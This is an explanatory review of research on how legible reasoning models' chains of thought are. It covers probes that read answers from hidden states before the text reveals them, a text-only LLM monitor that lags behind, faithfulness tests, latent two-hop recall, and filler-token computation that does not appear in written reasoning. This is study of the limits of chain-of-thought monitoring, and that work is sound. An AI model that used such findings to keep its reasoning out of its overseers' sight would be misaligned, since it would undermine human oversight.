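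The easy questions come from MMLU-Redux, a re-checked edition of MMLU. Boppana and colleagues removed the questions that annotators had flagged as faulty, which left 5,280, and held out 528 of these for testing. The hard questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Questions in both sets have four options, so the same probe can be used on each. Most MMLU questions need recall, while GPQA questions usually need several steps of reasoning.

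### A probe that reads many tokens

The probes that predicted yes/no answers at the end of a prompt were always applied to the same kind of token. Here a single probe has to work at any point in a reasoning chain that may run to thousands of tokens, most of which have little to do with the answer. In R1, a linear probe using one hidden state at a time was right 31.85 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It did slightly better than chance only in the upper half of the layers and towards the very end of the chain.

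An attention probe takes in all the hidden states up to the current token and learns which ones to rely on. If h₁, …, h_T are the states at one layer, it computes

weight(j) = exp(q·h_j) / Σₖ exp(q·h_k)

scores = Σⱼ weight(j) · V h_j

Training adjusts the vector q, which determines how much each token counts, and the matrix V, which turns a state into one score per option. A softmax over the four scores gives probabilities. Suppose the state at token 400 strongly favours option B and the next fifty tokens are filler. A linear probe applied at token 450 uses only the state of a filler token, while an attention probe can still give most of the weight to token 400. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kantamneni and colleagues introduced this design in 2025. An attention probe takes little compute to run as a model writes, because the sums in the numerator and denominator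 can be kept as running totals.

Boppana and colleagues trained one such probe per layer to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong. They cut the training chains at random points so that the probe would not depend on length. The best probe for R1, at layer 32, scored 87.98 per cent. The score is averaged over every position in a chain and then over questions, so one this high requires the answer to be readable early in most chains.

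The gap between 32 and 88 per cent is probably real, but its size depends on tuning. The attention probe scored from 25.5 to 88.0 per cent under the nine settings the researchers tried, and they used the best of these for the linear probe without tuning it separately. They also seem to have chosen the settings and the best layer by accuracy on the test questions, which would slightly inflate the 88 per cent figure.

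A probe that pools across tokens, unlike a single-token probe, can combine information from different positions that the model itself has not yet combined. For example, if the state after option B indicates that B looks right and the state after option D indicates that D looks doubtful, the probe can add these up and pick B even if the model has not yet compared the options. Boppana and colleagues trained a control probe on random labels, which scored 28.24 per cent, and concluded that their probes read out information without extra computation. However, as in the arithmetic studies, such a control can't detect whether a probe is combining information that the model has kept separate.

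### Forced answers and a monitor that sees only the text

Forced answering helps with this problem because the model itself has to produce the answer. Boppana and colleagues forced an answer after each paragraph of reasoning and recorded the probabilities of the four answer letters. On MMLU, R1's forced answers were about as accurate as the probe from the start of its reasoning. Where the two disagreed early on, the forced answer was right more often. So R1 could already use the early information to answer, without a probe to combine it.

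This also partly addresses the warning in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* against treating an early reading as a commitment. When the researchers ask R1 for an answer on MMLU, its output usually favours the eventual answer too. Neither method shows that the later text cannot change the answer.

The third measurement uses only the written text. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the question, the options and the chain so far, and infers which option the first model will choose. Its prompt tells it not to solve the question itself, to treat a neutral discussion of the options as no evidence, and to reply "N/A" when the text gives no clear direction. Because the prompt asks for caution, this monitor will probably recognise a commitment somewhat later than a less cautious one would, so part of any gap between probe and monitor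 depends on how the prompt is written.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer is already right and nearly certain but the text has not yet revealed the answer. They don't mean that the model is being deceptive. In one MMLU question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe for R1 gave option B a probability above 90 per cent as soon as the prompt ended. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

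On a question about Python code, by contrast, the probe favoured the option that fits Python 2, and its confidence reached about 90 per cent after R1 had discussed each choice. At step 38, R1 discussed the differences in Python 3 and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. Stopping the model when the probe reached 90 per cent confidence could have produced the wrong answer.

### The performativity rate

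To compare models, Boppana and colleagues plot each method's accuracy against relative position in the chain. They fit a smooth quadratic curve, take its slope in each 5 per cent of the chain, and average the differences:

rate = | average slope of probe accuracy − average slope of monitor accuracy |

They calculate a second rate with forced answering in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
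|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The average slope of a curve over the whole chain is its final value minus its starting value. If the absolute value comes after the averaging, as it seems to in the formula, the rate is therefore how much the probe's lead over the monitor shrinks. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 while the monitor's rises from 0.35 to 0.92, the lead falls from 0.45 to 0.03 and the rate is 0.42, about the figure for R1 on MMLU.

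The probe can be ahead of the monitor even when the rate is low. If the probe rose from 0.45 to 0.95 and the monitor from 0.25 to 0.75, the lead would be 20 points throughout and the rate would be zero. R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA means the two curves rose nearly in parallel. Boppana and colleagues report that the probe and the forced answers were somewhat ahead of the monitor on GPQA too, but started much lower than on MMLU.

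Even on the hard questions, the start of R1's reasoning contains some information about its eventual answer. At that point on GPQA, at least one of the probe and the forced answer already matched the eventual answer in about 60 per cent of cases. With two independent random guesses, at least one would match in 44 per cent.

In both models and under both methods, the rate is higher on MMLU than on GPQA, but the size of the gap differs greatly. The probe's rate is about 35 times as high on MMLU as on GPQA in R1, and less than twice as high in GPT-OSS. On the hard questions alone, GPT-OSS's rate is 19 times R1's. The GPT-OSS results therefore don't support the conclusion, which the R1 results alone might suggest, that hard questions remove performative reasoning.

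Part of the difference could come from the probes. Boppana and colleagues trained them on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA, where the probes were 67.8 per cent accurate in R1 but only 50.7 per cent in GPT-OSS. Further training on about 20 GPQA questions changed neither figure by more than 0.2 points, though 20 questions may be too few to help. Poor transfer can't be the whole explanation, because forced answering doesn't use a probe and still gives 0.185 against 0.010.

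The curves for GPT-OSS are also noisier because it writes fewer steps. The GPQA test set has only 157 questions, so an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points. R1's rate could therefore plausibly be several times 0.012, but sampling error alone is unlikely to produce 0.227.

### Stopping the chain early

If a model settles on its answer early, stopping there should reduce accuracy only slightly. Boppana and colleagues ended the chain of thought once the probe's probability for one option passed a threshold (95 per cent for R1) and took that option as the answer. This time they scored it against the correct answer. The table gives the results from Goodfire's summary of *Reasoning Theater*.

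| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of the full chain's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

By this measure the two models look much more alike. Both can drop over 60 per cent of their tokens on MMLU and roughly 30 per cent on GPQA. GPT-OSS saves less than R1 on GPQA, although going by the performativity rate, more of its text there should be dispensable. The GPT-OSS probe was overconfident on GPQA, but this can't explain the smaller savings, because an overconfident probe stops too soon and makes savings look larger.

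The two measures can differ because a model may state its answer and then generate a thousand more tokens checking it. Those tokens can be cut without much loss, but they aren't performative, because a monitor can already see the answer. This may be why R1's token savings on hard questions are substantial even though its performativity rate is almost zero. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports a similar pattern on its harder benchmarks, where about 32 to 67 per cent of the reasoning tokens came after the forced answer had changed for the last time.

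### Turning points in the text

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues asked whether such moments accompany real changes in the hidden states. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each step as a backtrack, a realisation, a reconsideration or none of these, and they call steps in the first three categories "inflections".

They first compared whole responses. A response counted as high-confidence if the probe's confidence in its final answer stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. On MMLU, this applied to 215 of 522 responses from R1 and 124 of 514 from GPT-OSS. R1 wrote 0.020 inflections per step in high-confidence responses and 0.045 in the others, while GPT-OSS wrote 0.053 and 0.096. GPT-OSS reconsiders more often overall, but in both models the other responses contain about twice as many inflections per step as the high-confidence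 ones. The paper's abstract says inflections occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, which overstates a twofold difference.

The timing of probe shifts and inflections within a response differed between models. Boppana and colleagues defined a probe shift as a change of at least 20 points in the top option's probability from one step to the next, and looked for inflections within ten steps. In R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, and inflections did little to predict later shifts. This is consistent with the text reflecting a change that has already happened inside the model. The pattern disappeared on GPQA.

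For GPT-OSS, the paper's main text reports the reverse order: inflections seem to come before probe shifts on both sets of questions. This would fit a model that changes its answer because of what it has written. But the appendix reports that, on MMLU, GPT-OSS reconsidered 59 per cent of the time after a probe shift and 35 per cent of the time without one, which is the same order as in R1. In some settings, inflections also predicted later shifts.

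The results change considerably with the window and the threshold. In R1 the effect is strongest when a shift means a change of 50 points and the window is 2 to 10 steps. Results for a ten-step window are also hard to compare between the models, because at their average rates on MMLU, ten steps contain about 0.9 inflections in GPT-OSS and 0.4 in R1. In GPT-OSS an inflection will therefore often fall near a shift by chance. Boppana and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence in short windows doesn't capture the relation consistently. The evidence is too unstable to show that the two families differ in whether the text or the hidden states change first.

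### Five sizes on one benchmark

The size comparison uses MMLU and five models with DeepSeek-R1 in their names. Four are small models that DeepSeek made by distillation, training existing models on text that R1 had written. Boppana and colleagues left out GPQA because it was so hard for the small models that their answers concentrated on certain letters.

The best probe's average accuracy rises with model size, from 55.4 per cent at 1.5B to 64.5 at 7B, 71.8 at 14B, 73.4 at 32B and 88.0 at 671B. Probes can predict the answer near the end of the chain in every model, so the differences mostly reflect how early they can do so. The answer gradually becomes easier to predict as the 1.5B model writes, while the better probes on the 32B model can predict it well before the reasoning starts. The probe's lead over the monitor is smaller in the small models, especially in the first half of the chain.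 Boppana and colleagues take this to mean that small models need more of their written reasoning to reach an answer.

The trend is very uneven. From 7B to 32B, the number of parameters grows more than fourfold and accuracy rises by 9 points, with nearly all of that gain between 7B and 14B. The 14B and 32B models have about the same forced-answer accuracy and probe accuracy at the start of the chain. The big jump comes between 32B and 671B.

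Some of the irregularity may come from the probes. At 14B, the probes at most layers failed to detect the answer, and at 32B the results also varied erratically from layer to layer. Boppana and colleagues suspect that probe training was unstable. They trained the probes for the four small models with a higher learning rate than any they had tried in their search on R1, so the probes may not be equally good at every size.

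Forced answering also behaves differently in the small models. In R1 it is about as accurate as the probe. At 1.5B and 7B the probe is more accurate throughout the chain, and at 14B and 32B forced-answer accuracy drops in the second half, even though the model is closer to finishing. The small models' training may rarely have covered reasoning that ends abruptly, or the forced answer may depend on whatever the model is working out at that moment. Either way, the probe predicts the small models' answers better than forced answering does, which weakens the claim that these models have already settled on an answer.

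Han and colleagues also found no early readable answer when they tried to reproduce the early signal in DeepSeek's 7B distilled model. They ran it on 1,000 MMLU-Redux questions, and it produced an answer within 4,096 tokens on 670 of them. Their probe pooled only the last 64 tokens, while the original could use the whole chain so far, and one of their controls failed. The result could reflect a weaker probe, or the early signal could be faint in a model of this size.

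### What else changes with size

The five models differ in more than size. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the 1.5B and 7B versions come from Qwen2.5-Math, which has extra training on mathematics, while the 14B and 32B versions come from the general Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek trained each for two or three passes through about 800,000 examples. The 7-point rise in accuracy from 7B to 14B therefore coincides with a change from a mathematics model to a general one, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

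DeepSeek-R1, the largest of the five models, is a mixture-of-experts model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning from its own DeepSeek-V3, not a bigger version of the other four. According to DeepSeek's model card, only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. By that count R1 is close in size to the 32B model, yet its probe accuracy is almost 15 points higher. The cause could be the knowledge stored in the remaining parameters, the training, or the architecture, and a chart with model size on one axis can't separate them.

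The distilled models also learned from an earlier version of R1 than the one Boppana and colleagues tested. DeepSeek released the distilled models in January 2025, and the tested version, R1-0528, is an upgrade from May of that year. The two versions are the same size, but the newer one is more capable. DeepSeek's figures, reproduced on Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528* page, show a rise from 71.5 to 81.0 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, but only from 92.9 to 93.4 per cent on MMLU-Redux.

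Depth doesn't increase evenly along the series either. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists the general Qwen2.5 models with 28 layers at both 1.5B and 7B, 48 at 14B and 64 at 32B. The probes show a large gain between 1.5B and 7B and a small one between 14B and 32B, the opposite of what we would expect if depth determined how much a model could work out before writing.

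Comparisons on a fixed benchmark have another confound, because the same questions are easier for a more capable model. The general Qwen2.5 models at these four sizes score 60.9, 74.2, 79.7 and 83.3 per cent on MMLU before any distillation. Han and colleagues' 7B model got 69.9 per cent of the MMLU-Redux questions it answered right, against 93.4 per cent for R1-0528. According to Goodfire's summary, Boppana and colleagues think relative difficulty is the likely reason for the trend with size. If so, that trend and the difference between MMLU and GPQA both reflect how hard the questions are for the model.

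DeepSeek's scores on GPQA-Diamond give a rough index of ability that is separate from the probes.

| Model | Probe accuracy on MMLU | Score on GPQA-Diamond | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.4% | 33.8% | Qwen2.5-Math |
| 7B | 64.5% | 49.1% | Qwen2.5-Math |
| 14B | 71.8% | 59.1% | Qwen2.5 |
| 32B | 73.4% | 62.1% | Qwen2.5 |
| 671B (R1-0528) | 88.0% | 81.0% | DeepSeek-V3 |

From 7B to 14B, the number of parameters doubles, ability rises by 10 points and probe accuracy by 7. From 14B to 32B, the number of parameters more than doubles, but ability rises by only 3 points and probe accuracy by less than 2. Readability thus seems to follow ability more closely than size. Five models are too few to establish this, particularly when one of them differs from the rest in many ways.

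### Separating size from difficulty

An experiment that separates the two has to compare models on questions that are equally hard for each of them. Suppose researchers ask a small and a large model the same 1,000 questions many times and, for each model, group the questions by how often it gets them right. The invented numbers below show the share of questions in each group whose answer is readable at the start of the chain.

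| Difficulty for the model | Questions, small model | Questions, large model | Readable early, small model | Readable early, large model, if only difficulty matters | Readable early, large model, if size matters too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 700 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Medium | 300 | 200 | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Hard | 500 | 100 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 51% | 78% | 84.5% |

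When only difficulty matters, the two models behave identically on equally hard questions, and the large model leads by 27 points overall only because more of the questions are easy for it. When size also matters, the lead is 33.5 points. Giving the large model the small model's mix of easy and hard questions lowers its total from 84.5 to 60 per cent, so 24.5 points of the lead come from the mix and 9 from size. The bottom row alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

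The main practical difficulty is getting data for every group, including small models on questions that are easy for them and R1 on questions that are hard for it. Boppana and colleagues have hard questions for R1, but they ran the small models only on MMLU and report one average for each, which mixes easy and hard questions. The researchers could separate these with the data they already have. They should use one batch of answers to sort the questions and another to time them, since a few lucky answers can put a question in the easy group. They should also avoid measuring difficulty by accuracy without reasoning, because that is nearly the same as measuring whether the answer is available at the start.

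Item response theory, which test designers use to grade exam questions, offers a finer scale than three groups. In its simplest form,

P(model m answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(dᵢ − θₘ))

where dᵢ is the question's difficulty and θₘ the model's ability. The difference dᵢ − θₘ is then the question's difficulty for that model. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses difficulty estimates from this theory to compare reasoning models with matched baselines. Researchers could predict early readability from dᵢ − θₘ and the logarithm of model size together, and see whether size still has an effect.

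*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) applies the idea of model-relative difficulty to the related question of whether a model follows its written reasoning after researchers have tampered with it. The models still reached the right answer on easy questions but followed the altered text on hard ones, even when it was wrong. The effect varied sevenfold between MMLU subjects and was steeper for the weaker model. Difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and the type of tampering for 0.8 per cent, but this comparison gives no estimate of how much model size would explain. Training for reasoning also partly offset the effect of difficulty in a distilled R1 model, so an experiment on size should hold the training recipe constant as well.

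Ability and size rise together in most model series, so their effects are hard to separate statistically, however many questions are used. The experiment therefore needs models that differ mainly in one or the other. R1 and R1-0528 are the same size but differ by nearly 10 points on GPQA, so if difficulty is what matters, R1-0528's answers should be readable earlier on those questions. DeepSeek's 32B and 70B distilled models differ twofold in size but score similarly on GPQA, at 62.1 and 65.2 per cent, although the 70B model is based on Llama and the 32B on Qwen. The failed probes at 14B also leave it unclear whether the probes are equally sensitive in every model, which could be tested by planting a signal of known strength in each.

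## What models of different sizes answer without written reasoning

Outsiders can't probe or patch the hidden states of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, but they can withhold the chain of thought, or tamper with it, and see how the answers change. These tests need only the model's output, which also makes it practical to compare many model sizes and generations.

### Tampering with the chain

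*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* introduced the method of forcing a model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning. Its main experiments used a 175B-parameter chat model from Anthropic and eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains of thought averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. Lanham and colleagues truncated the chains, and they also had another model insert a mistake into one sentence and let the chat model continue from there.

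A curve for each task plots how often the answer matched the original against the share of the chain that came before the cut or the mistake. The area above the curve measures reliance on the chain and is 0 if the answer never changes.

| Task | Reliance, chain cut | Reliance, mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
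| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC, hard set | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC, easy set | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra and less than 10 per cent of the time on the three school-science sets. How often it changed the answer did not simply follow how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA it added one point of accuracy but had the second-highest rate of changed answers. It must have turned right answers into wrong ones about as often as the reverse, so comparing accuracies alone would have missed most of its effect.

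High accuracy also limits how much reliance the measure can detect. If a model answers a share p of questions correctly without a chain and a share q with one, the two sets of answers must agree on at least p + q − 1 of the questions, which is about 92 per cent on the easy ARC set. The low reliance there partly reflects how easy the questions are for the model.

The researchers ran two further tests to find out why the chain improved accuracy. When they replaced it with a row of dots up to the same length, accuracy was no higher than without a chain, and on two tasks it fell slightly. When another model reworded the chain without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same as with the original wording. In this model, then, the benefit came from the meaning of the sentences, not from the extra tokens alone.

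### How reliance changed with size

Lanham and colleagues compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters by counting how often each gave the same answer with and without a written chain of thought. The 13B model changed its answer more often than the 175B model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than any other size on six. Models below 13B gained little or no accuracy from a chain of thought, so they probably couldn't use one well, while the larger models increasingly didn't need one.

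Addition problems allowed a cleaner test because the researchers could set the difficulty. The sums had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. On every kind of sum, larger models more often gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, and any given model did so more often on easier sums. How much a model relies on written reasoning therefore depends on how hard the task is for that model, which probably also explains why probes find answers earlier in the larger DeepSeek-R1 models.

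The size series came from one developer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) asked whether other families also begin to rely less on the chain at around 13B parameters, and whether that size changes with task difficulty. It also questioned the measure, because a larger model may already hold in its weights the knowledge that a chain would spell out. Its answer would stay the same with or without the chain, even if the chain described its reasoning correctly.

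### Combining two facts in one pass

An arithmetic problem contains all the numbers a model needs to solve it. Researchers also test whether a model can recall a fact and immediately use it to recall a second one, which they call two-hop recall. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then retrieve his mother's name, Lula, without writing his name in between.

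Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both steps in LLaMA-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. They measured recall of the singer with the logit lens, at the last token of the phrase that describes him:

recall(h) = log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" under the lens

They checked whether recall was higher than in the same prompt with a different song, such as "Thriller". For the second step, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises recall fastest:

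h′ = h + α ∇recall(h)

They then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If it did, the model was using the singer's identity to find the mother. Chance is 50 per cent on both tests. The table gives the result for the best layer.

| LLaMA-2 size | Description raises recall of the singer | Raising recall moves the answer the right way | Prompt types above 80% on recall | Prompt types above 80% on use |
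|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 64% | 18 of 52 | 10 of 52 |
| 13B | 72% | 65% | 25 of 52 | 7 of 52 |
| 70B | 78% | 61% | 34 of 52 | 5 of 52 |

Larger models identified the singer more reliably but were no better at using his identity. Yang and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding by Ofir Press and others that the compositionality gap did not shrink as models grew. This gap is the share of cases in which a model answers both simple questions correctly but gets the combined one wrong. These results are averages, and they differed greatly between types of question. For questions about the president of the country with a given anthem, the evidence for both steps was strong at all three sizes.

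The order of the layers may explain why the second step lags. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) examined models from 6.9B to 70B and found that they identify the intermediate person or place in the early layers, at the last token of its description, and search for the second fact later. If the singer's name emerges after the layers that would look up his mother, the model can't go back to them in the same pass. Copying hidden states from later layers into earlier ones let the model use those layers again, which corrected up to 66 per cent of previously wrong answers. Adding layers evidently isn't enough to fix the problem, since it persists in LLaMA-2 70B, which has 80 layers compared with 32 in the 7B model.

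Correct answers are also ambiguous, because a model may have seen the song and the mother's name together in training and learned the association directly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) excluded this by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Models can therefore do two-hop recall without a memorised shortcut, but success depends on how they learned the facts as well as on how capable they are. Merin's clamping test, which used questions about the capital of a city's country, also found that the unwritten intermediate value was in use.

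As of August 2026, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes the gap as persistent, and notes that higher layers often fail to use an intermediate name that the model has retrieved correctly. But newer models can do much more than LLaMA-2. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models for a letter of a name that they had to recall first, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek V3 answered 61 per cent correctly, Moonshot's Kimi K2 69 per cent and Qwen 3 480B 43 per cent. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's result that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answers 18 per cent of three-hop questions without written reasoning.

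### Thirteen recent models on the same sums

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models on calculations with reasoning switched off. One task has five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and the other multiplies two four-digit numbers. Each prompt included ten worked examples that gave only the answer, and where possible the researchers started the model's reply with "Answer:" to keep it from writing out steps. They repeated the test with the numbers from 1 to 100 inserted before each answer. These filler tokens are the same for every question, so they contain no information about any of them.

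The table shows accuracy without filler and the change in percentage points when the researchers added it. An asterisk marks models that don't let users write the start of the reply.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Change with filler | Multiplication | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
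| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
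| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

No single scale of ability without written reasoning fits these figures. Qwen3.5-397B is nearly perfect at multiplication but solves fewer than one in five of the nested problems, while Claude Opus 4.5 does much better on the nested problems and much worse on multiplication. A longer chain of dependent steps requires something different from a wide calculation, and training seems to prepare some model families better for one than the other.

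Newer models are not always better. From Opus 4.5 to 4.6, accuracy rises by 16 points on nested arithmetic and falls by 6 on multiplication. GLM-5 beats GLM-4.7 only on multiplication. By contrast, GPT-5.5 gets almost everything right, while GPT-5.2 got a quarter to a third right. If the setting that disables reasoning worked as intended, GPT-5.5 can do in its layers what most other models here can't do without writing out their reasoning, but outsiders can't confirm that no hidden reasoning ran.

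Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because they couldn't control how each provider runs its models. In their tests, Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3 per cent on multiplication and 18.9 per cent on nested arithmetic through a provider, but 90.6 per cent and nearly zero when they ran it themselves.

Comparing one model with its reasoning on and off avoids part of this problem. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) did this with questions about nested sentences like the one in its title. With thinking on, Claude's accuracy on hard questions about plausible sentences at the paper's complexity level 6 rose from 18.0 to 58.8 per cent. Claude gained more on sentences that describe unlikely events, where guessing from plausibility fails, whereas Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible ones. Reasoning may therefore make up for different weaknesses in different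 model families.

### Gains from filler tokens

A 2023 experiment found no benefit from adding meaningless dots, and Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them either. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) correctly warned against extrapolating from those models to larger ones. According to Brauer and colleagues, Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18 to 34 per cent, with no special training.

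Brauer and colleagues found gains in open models too. Their prompts contained five worked examples with filler between the question and the answer.

| Accuracy without → with filler | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recalled number plus a given one | 54% → 72% | – | – |
| Sum of two recalled numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Letter of a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
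| Chain of linked equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so training a model to write long chains of reasoning doesn't remove the effect. Qwen 3 480B is similar in size but gained only 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition, so size alone isn't sufficient to produce the effect.

The same model can also gain in one experiment and not in another. Kimi K2.5 improved by half on linked equations, yet in the 13-model comparison it gained nothing on nested arithmetic, which also requires a chain of dependent steps. The results for DeepSeek V3 and V3.2 differ between the experiments in the same way. The two experiments used different tasks, numbers of worked examples and filler, and at least the filler can reverse a result. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler on multiplication in Qwen3-235B. Random numbers and the digits of pi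 lowered accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples but raised it when there were ten. Counting did nothing for this model with ten examples, but it was the best filler for Claude Opus 4.5. The zero gains for Qwen in the table of 13 models thus show only that counting didn't help.

The largest gain in that table, 30 points for Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, deserves the least trust. Users can't write the start of this model's reply, so it has to produce the filler itself, and the researchers caution that results obtained this way may be selective. The margin of error for its 91.7 per cent accuracy with filler is about twice as wide as for Opus 4.5. At that accuracy, such a wide margin implies fewer than a tenth as many scored answers as for Opus 4.5. The model may have been scored mainly on problems it was more likely to get right.

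Meaningless tokens can help because each one gives the network another position at which to run all its layers, and the answer position can then read the results through attention. This adds parallel computation but not depth, because a fixed token passes no new result back to the first layer. Linked equations need several steps in order, so the gain on them suggests that the models were not using all their depth when they had to answer immediately.

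Hidden states in the open models support this account. In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens shows the first recalled number early in the filler, the second later, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model gets the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appear but the sum does not, much as LLaMA-2 could identify the singer without using that information. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed only in the recalled fact and moved the stored states at the filler positions from the first question to the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave it in 13 per cent of cases.

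### Gains from repeating the question

Researchers can also give the model the question twice instead of adding meaningless tokens. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this without reasoning on seven models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly reduced it in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21 to 97 per cent.

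Repeating the prompt probably helps because a token can draw only on earlier tokens. If a prompt gives the list before the question, the model processes every name before reaching the question. In the second copy, each name comes after the question from the first copy. The gains on multiple-choice tests fit this explanation, because they were larger when the options came before the question than after it.

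Padding the prompt with dots to the same length didn't help. However, Brauer and colleagues found large gains from dots in DeepSeek V3, one of the seven models. The padded prompts included an instruction to ignore the dots and no worked examples containing them, and the two studies used mostly different tests, so a null result with filler may reflect the prompt more than the model.

When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the question helped significantly in 5 of 28 cases, hurt in 1 and made no clear difference in the rest. Leviathan and colleagues note that written reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway. Such reasoning may therefore help partly by letting the model read the question a second time. This would also fit the finding that models solving linked equations work from the copy they have just written.

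Repeating the prompt may not help every model family. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test in 43 languages, it helped a GPT model without reasoning but not Claude Haiku. The paper describes this as consistent with Leviathan and colleagues, but they reported improvements in all seven models they tested, including Claude 3 Haiku. Differences between the questions, or between versions of Haiku, could explain the conflict.

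### Why the same answer need not mean the same computation

A model that can answer a question without written reasoning may still use the reasoning it writes. The five chat models that judged anachronisms could mostly answer without written reasoning, but they still used it when they produced it.

The internal computation can also change when a chain is present. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 on 500 systems of equations. With no filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same order of depth but spread across the filler positions. With a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues present this as a visual comparison on one task and don't claim to have shown that the algorithms differ. Their result does agree with the difference Merin found in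 Qwen2.5-7B between answering at once and writing a chain.

A low score without written reasoning is also hard to interpret, because the prompt may prevent a model from showing what it can do. With lists of animals or colours as filler, Qwen3.5-397B fell to nearly zero on multiplication because it wrote long replies instead of short answers. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff, 2025) deals with the format problem by having the model indicate its solution through the language it starts its reply in, so it has to choose before writing anything. But the model then also has to suppress its habit of replying in the language of the prompt, and that habit could cause a wrong choice.

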